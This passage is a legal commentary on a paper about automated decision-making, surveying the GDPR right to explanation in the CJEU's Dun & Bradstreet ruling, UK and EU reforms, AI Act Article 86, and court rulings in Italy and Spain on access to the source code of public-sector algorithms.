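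Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles had a better reply, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it, who is probably not a programmer, can understand it and use it to exercise other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Someone who knows their own inputs and how the system treats them can usually work out why it decided as it did. This argument relies on the binding text of Articles 13 to 15, so it holds even if recital 71 has no legal weight.

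The issue reached the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It never explained why the operator had received the opposite impression.

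The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it produced. Even if the process is complex, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court relied on recital 71, as the article had, but it found the right in Article 15. Its main reason, that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, was closer to Selbst and Powles's.

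According to the CJEU, it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank could tell an applicant, for instance, that it would have granted the loan if they had earned €200 more a month. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such explanations in another 2017 paper, written with Chris Russell, as a way to help people without opening the black box. Both sides of the earlier dispute can therefore find something they wanted in the judgment.

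### Access to the algorithm itself

Noto La Diega argued that companies must both disclose the algorithm and explain the reasons for the decision in non-technical terms. The regulators said in their guidelines that disclosing the full algorithm was not necessary. He replied that an applicant has a legitimate interest in asking an expert to analyse it, and again invoked the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

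The CJEU agreed with him that handing over a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. But it also quoted the regulators' view that companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The court reasoned that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. This is a good reason not to give applicants a formula instead of an explanation, but a weaker reason to withhold the formula when they also get an explanation, since an expert might understand what the applicant does not.

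CK's case illustrates why an applicant might want both. An explanation comes from the company whose decision is in dispute, and the Austrian court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false. An expert appointed by that court thought the company should provide the formula, the values it had assigned to CK for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought it should also provide a list of scores calculated in the same way over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Austrian court believed that nobody could verify the explanation with anything less. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposals, but said that CK could obtain the actual credit profile and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why it differed from what she had been told.

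Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret allowed it to disclose nothing further. Noto La Diega accepts that courts must balance intellectual property against the right of access. But he approves of the regulators' view that companies can't use intellectual property to deny access or refuse information. He adds that, in principle, intellectual property cannot limit any of a person's other rights under the GDPR.

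The CJEU confirmed that trade secrets must be balanced against the person's right of access. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because a country can't fix the result of the balancing in advance. The applicant may still see only part of the information if the authority or court decides to protect a trade secret.

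The judgment didn't settle whether trade secrets can limit other rights, but the paper's claim seems too broad. Article 23 of the GDPR lets governments restrict most of a person's rights, including those in Article 22, when necessary and proportionate to protect "the rights and freedoms of others", which could well include trade secrets.

Time may be the larger obstacle for an applicant. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The decision became final, but Vienna's city administration declined to enforce it even though the company had provided nothing further. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, and the dispute went back to Vienna. Few people would spend more than five years on a dispute over a €10 phone contract, though a ruling won by one person can help everyone the same company scores.

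### British law and data transfers

Noto La Diega warned that the UK was about to fall short of Article 22, and that the EU might respond by restricting transfers of personal data. The UK's Data Protection Act 1998 let people give notice that they did not want solely automated decisions, but it contained no general prohibition on them. He expected this system to survive the Data Protection Bill then before Parliament, because the bill's only new clause on the subject concerned decisions authorised by law.

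He misread the bill, which said little about the other decisions because the GDPR already covered them and applied directly in the UK. The Data Protection Act 2018 repealed the 1998 rules. When the GDPR stopped applying there at the end of 2020, after Brexit, the UK kept a nearly identical Article 22 in its own version. In June 2021 the European Commission decided that British data protection was adequate, which allows personal data to move from the EU to the UK without extra safeguards.

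The UK diverged later, when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that prohibit solely automated decisions in principle only when they use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender that uses ordinary financial data no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it must still tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The new rules are weaker than the general prohibition Noto La Diega wanted. Even so, the Commission renewed its adequacy decision for the UK in December 2025, after the Act had passed, and the renewal lasts until December 2031. The warning about data transfers has not come true so far, although the CJEU could still overturn the decision, as it has twice done with similar arrangements for the United States.

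### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

The EU has considered loosening Article 22 as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let companies use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which is the opposite of Noto La Diega's reading of "necessary".

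National governments resisted the proposal. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. That text was not binding, so the changes could return. The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On 17 November, the page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR amendments as planned. At the start of December 2026, the original Article 22 remained in force in the EU.

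The EU's AI Act offers another right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes most programs for assessing people's creditworthiness. The person affected may ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. As agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, this right, unlike Article 22, applies even when a human is involved, so it could help applicants whose bank has a human make the final decision. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

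It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, and postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date seems unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply.

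## Freedom of information: the Italian teachers' case, and how the article has been cited

People affected by a public body's automated decisions may be able to demand the program that made them. Noto La Diega's example is from Italy. For the 2016/17 school year, the education ministry used software to decide which teachers could move between provinces and where they would work. In *Government by Algorithms at the Light of Freedom of Information Regimes*, Gutiérrez David (2023) reports that thousands of teachers were placed hundreds of miles from home, although there were vacancies much closer. A teachers' union, Gilda-Unams, asked to see the algorithm so that it could defend its members.

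The ministry gave the union a memorandum from HPE Services, which had written the program. Five pages summarised the transfer rules, and the rest described how the program prepared its input data, assigned areas and schools, and distributed the results. The union's lawyer objected that the description left out some of the conditions in the teachers' collective agreement, and asked for the source code. The ministry refused, arguing that source code is not an administrative document and that copyright protects software. The union sued, and on 22 March 2017 the regional administrative court in Rome, TAR Lazio (2017), ordered the ministry to hand over the code within 30 days.

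### Why the program counted as a document

Italy's Law 241 of 1990 gives people access to administrative documents. It defines these as any representation, in any medium, of the content of official acts, if a public body holds it and it concerns an activity of public interest. The ministry argued that this covers acts recorded on tape or video as well as on paper, but that a program is not an act. The court replied that the program alone had determined each teacher's post, so the whole procedure had taken place inside it. The court's reasoning went further than the union's claim that the algorithm was so closely tied to the final act that the law should treat it as equivalent.

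The court distinguished between typing a decision on a computer and letting the computer determine its content. Noto La Diega uses this distinction to answer the objection that the public could then demand the source code of Microsoft Word whenever an official writes a letter with it. Word helps an official write up a decision, whereas the ministry's program made the decision itself. According to Gutiérrez David, American courts have drawn a similar line. In 1993 a court in Washington accepted that programs written for one health study were public records. In 1998 a Californian court held that a videoconferencing program was not, because it revealed nothing about how the energy department made decisions.

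TAR Lazio also answered several objections from legal scholars. The law covers private documents that a public body uses for public purposes, so it covered the program even though a private company had written it. Most people cannot read code, but the court held that the ministry's choice of an unusual tool could not reduce anyone's right of access, and that the teachers could hire an expert. The hardest objection was that the program merely carried out decisions the ministry had already made when it set the rules. The court thought the rules only outlined a decision and the program gave it specific content. This is persuasive, because the rules no longer explain the result if the program applies them wrongly.

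The court conceded that HPE's memorandum let an ordinary citizen understand how the program worked. But the memorandum came from the ministry's side, and nobody could use it to check for programming errors. An Austrian court later had the same concern about Dun & Bradstreet's account of its credit scores. Noto La Diega agrees with the Italian court, and again relies on the right to an effective remedy.

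Later findings about the code support the court's decision. According to the news site Molise Tabloid, engineers from two universities in Rome examined the code after the ministry released it. They called it confused, incomplete and redundant, and found that it mixed two programming languages, one of them very old, and handled its input data wrongly. The union had asked for this analysis, so it was not a neutral audit, but HPE's description was unlikely to mention such faults.

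### Copyright and the two rights of access

The ministry's copyright argument relied on a different law, the general right of citizen access that Italy has had since 2016. Anyone can use that right to scrutinise public bodies and take part in public debate, but the authorities may refuse a request when necessary to prevent concrete harm to certain private interests, including intellectual property and trade secrets. The older right under Law 241 belongs only to people with a direct, specific and current interest in the document, such as a candidate who wants to contest the result of a public competition. They cannot use it to scrutinise the administration in general, and the court found no exception in it for copyright works.

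The difference makes sense because the two rights have different purposes. General access in effect publishes a document to everyone, including the author's competitors, so the court thought it should be broad but give fairly little detail. A person defending their own legal position may need much more detail, but only for that purpose. The same person could therefore be refused a document under the general right but get it under the older one.

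The court accepted that the program was probably a copyright work. It reasoned that copyright protects the owner's economic interests, and that the union could copy the code without exploiting it commercially. The union could use the code only to defend its members, and would be liable to the owner if it used it for anything else. The court also assumed that the ministry held the economic rights, or at least that HPE did not, partly because HPE's memorandum had not mentioned any. HPE had the most obvious reason to object, but it was not a party to the case and so did not argue the point.

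Noto La Diega likes the result but not all of the reasoning. He points out that the reasoning resembles the American doctrine of fair use, whereas European copyright law has a closed list of exceptions, with no general one for non-commercial use. He would say instead that there is no infringement, because Italian copyright restricts only economic uses of a work. This is doubtful for software, since the EU's Software Directive gives the owner control over copying a program, whether or not the copying is commercial. His other argument is better. Public bodies normally own the copyright in their paper documents too, so the right of access would be worthless if copyright were a reason to refuse it. It would be odd for a ministry to gain a power to refuse access by switching from paper to software.

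He adds three arguments that the court could have used. First, Parliament put an intellectual property exception into the general right but not the older one, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. Second, the exception lists intellectual property as an example of economic and commercial interests, which the union's request did not threaten. Third, even under the general right, a refusal must be necessary to prevent actual harm, so a promise not to use the code commercially might overcome a refusal. He concludes that trade secrets and patents might not block the older right either. That is plausible, but the ministry had pleaded only copyright, and the court did not decide whether trade secrets or patents would block it.

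Other countries may decide such cases differently. Noto La Diega expected the UK to favour the owners of intellectual property, and decisions that Gutiérrez David describes partly support his prediction. In 2012 and 2013 the UK's Information Commissioner refused access to LiMA, a program used to produce medical reports on people claiming incapacity benefit. The Commissioner acknowledged the public concern about the program but gave more weight to the commercial interests of the government department and its supplier. In 2010, however, the Commissioner had supported releasing specifications for software that monitored student loan repayments.

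### Discretionary decisions

According to Noto La Diega, the judgment forbids public bodies to use such programs when they exercise discretion, that is, when the law leaves them a choice. He takes this to support his view that algorithms cannot replace human decision-makers. The court was less categorical. It readily accepted automation where the law dictates the outcome, because a program given the same data always reaches the same conclusion. It said that discretionary decisions were different, and that most scholars considered them incompatible with automation. But it also suggested that the real test might be the scientific one of whether the reasoning that leads to the decision can be reconstructed. It left the question open because assigning teachers to posts involved no discretion. In a footnote, Noto La Diega treats the scientific test as a passing remark, though the stricter view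 was arguably one too.

The distinction is also hard to reconcile with his argument that interpretation is always discretionary. If he is right, no public decision is safe to automate, including the transfers that the court was content to leave to a program. He accepts something close to this, saying there should always be some room for human intervention before a decision. The case gives him some practical support, though not quite as he claims. The ministry's program seems to have failed at a task that required no discretion, so software may misapply even clear rules.

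### Limits of this route

Freedom of information works only against public bodies and only after the decision. It is also of limited practical use because, as Noto La Diega acknowledges, few people can read source code. He notes that the applicant in Rome was a union, which could afford experts, and that when a system uses AI, the code may not reveal anything useful even to experts. He still thinks people should be able to get the code.

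### Whether the ruling was the first

The article's abstract calls the Italian ruling "the first known case" of a court using freedom of information law to order the release of source code. The article also mentions an earlier French dispute, in which a researcher requested the source code of a program that simulated income tax calculations. In January 2015 France's commission on access to administrative documents supported the request. Noto La Diega writes that the commission "obliged" the tax authority to release the code, but the commission's opinions are not binding.

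The claim to be first looks wrong, because the dispute went on to the Paris administrative court, which ruled for the researcher in 2016, a year before the judgment in Rome. The commission's opinion alone would not disprove the claim, since the commission is not a court. Gutiérrez David cites a commission opinion from October 2014 that supported access to software written for a museum in Lyon, except for commercially secret passages. In October 2016 the French parliament wrote the commission's approach into law by expressly classing source code used by the administration as an administrative document.

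### The Council of State

Italian teachers kept suing, and the later cases were about whether the ministry could use such programs at all. From 2018 the court in Rome held that an algorithm may not replace the human official in charge of a procedure, as Monterossi explains in *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency*. This view is closer to Noto La Diega's position than anything in the 2017 judgment. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more favourable to automation.

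The Council of State's ruling 2270/2019, of April 2019, concerned newly hired teachers. The program had assigned some of the highest-ranked teachers to posts far from home, in subjects and types of school they had not asked for, while lower-ranked teachers got the posts they wanted. The Council found the results illogical and irrational, and ordered the ministry to respect the rankings and preferences. But it also said the state should be encouraged to automate standardised procedures, because software works faster and reduces the risk of negligence or malice by officials.

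The Council's two main conditions were that people must be able to find out how the program decides and that a judge must be able to review it fully. According to Monterossi, the Council considered that the procedure could be invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the ministry had assigned the posts. That is a stronger remedy than access to the code, because an authority that cannot explain its own program can lose the case. The Council wanted people to exercise judgement when they design, test and update the program, not when it runs. It did not allow the program itself any discretion, and it required the designers to provide a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely.

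The Council dropped that limit in December 2019, in ruling 8472/2019, which decided an appeal by the ministry in a case about teachers' transfers (Consiglio di Stato, 2019). It saw no reason in principle to confine algorithms to non-discretionary decisions. The April ruling had called the algorithm an administrative act, but the Council now described it as a tool within the procedure, subject to the same checks as any other administrative procedure. Gutiérrez David concludes that the Council has no clear position on the legal status of software. The December ruling still goes against Noto La Diega on discretion, although the Council's insistence on transparency supports him.

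### The BOSCO judgment in Spain

People might lose the right to see a program if it is only a tool. Spain's Supreme Court avoided that result in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), which concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The discount is 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO returns yes or no, and the company has to follow the result. Applicants who don't qualify aren't told why. In 2024 the Spanish data protection authority classified this as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

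Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, believed that BOSCO wrongly rejected some widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require. In 2019 Spain's transparency council gave Civio access to the technical specification and test results but not to the source code, and two courts upheld the refusal. The Supreme Court overturned their decisions on 11 September 2025. Unlike the court in Rome, it held that the program was neither an administrative act nor a regulation, and that copyright protected it. But software is still public information under Spanish law, and copyright does not automatically bar access; the interests on both sides have to be weighed.

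The court gave copyright little weight because it exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, which matters much less when the state has created a program to carry out a public task. The authorities could also reduce the risk of misuse by forbidding Civio to share the code or use it for anything else. In favour of disclosure, the court considered the rights of people at risk of energy poverty and the risk that a single error in an automated system could affect a great many of them. A description of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because only the code would show whether the program followed the law.

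Security was the harder issue. The lower courts had accepted evidence that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach databases containing tax records or information about disability and gender violence. The Supreme Court could not reopen that finding of fact. But the government's own experts had said that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any program more severe. The court reasoned that if such a general risk were enough, nobody could ever obtain source code. It added that outside scrutiny can also improve security, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. This is a good answer to a blanket refusal, but an authority might still be able to refuse if it can identify a specific danger.

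The judgment supports Noto La Diega's view that freedom of information should normally prevail over intellectual property, and in one respect it goes further than his Italian example. The Spanish right, much like Italy's general right of citizen access, can be used by anyone without giving a reason and has an express intellectual property exception, but Civio still won. The result might be different for a program that a private company owns and still sells, because the court relied heavily on the state's ownership of BOSCO.

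Some commentators read the judgment more broadly. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) welcomes it as a precedent for the freedom to study software, although the confidentiality terms the court suggested would not suit free software. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations because they also determine decisions in advance. This goes further than the court, which denied that BOSCO was a regulation.

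### How the article has been cited

Too few citations of the article have been confirmed to support a citation count or a judgement about its influence. Even work on the same litigation may draw on other scholars instead. For example, Gutiérrez David relies on Orofino, Mancosu, and Cavallaro and Smorto, not Noto La Diega, when she sets out the dispute over whether the ministry's program was an administrative act.
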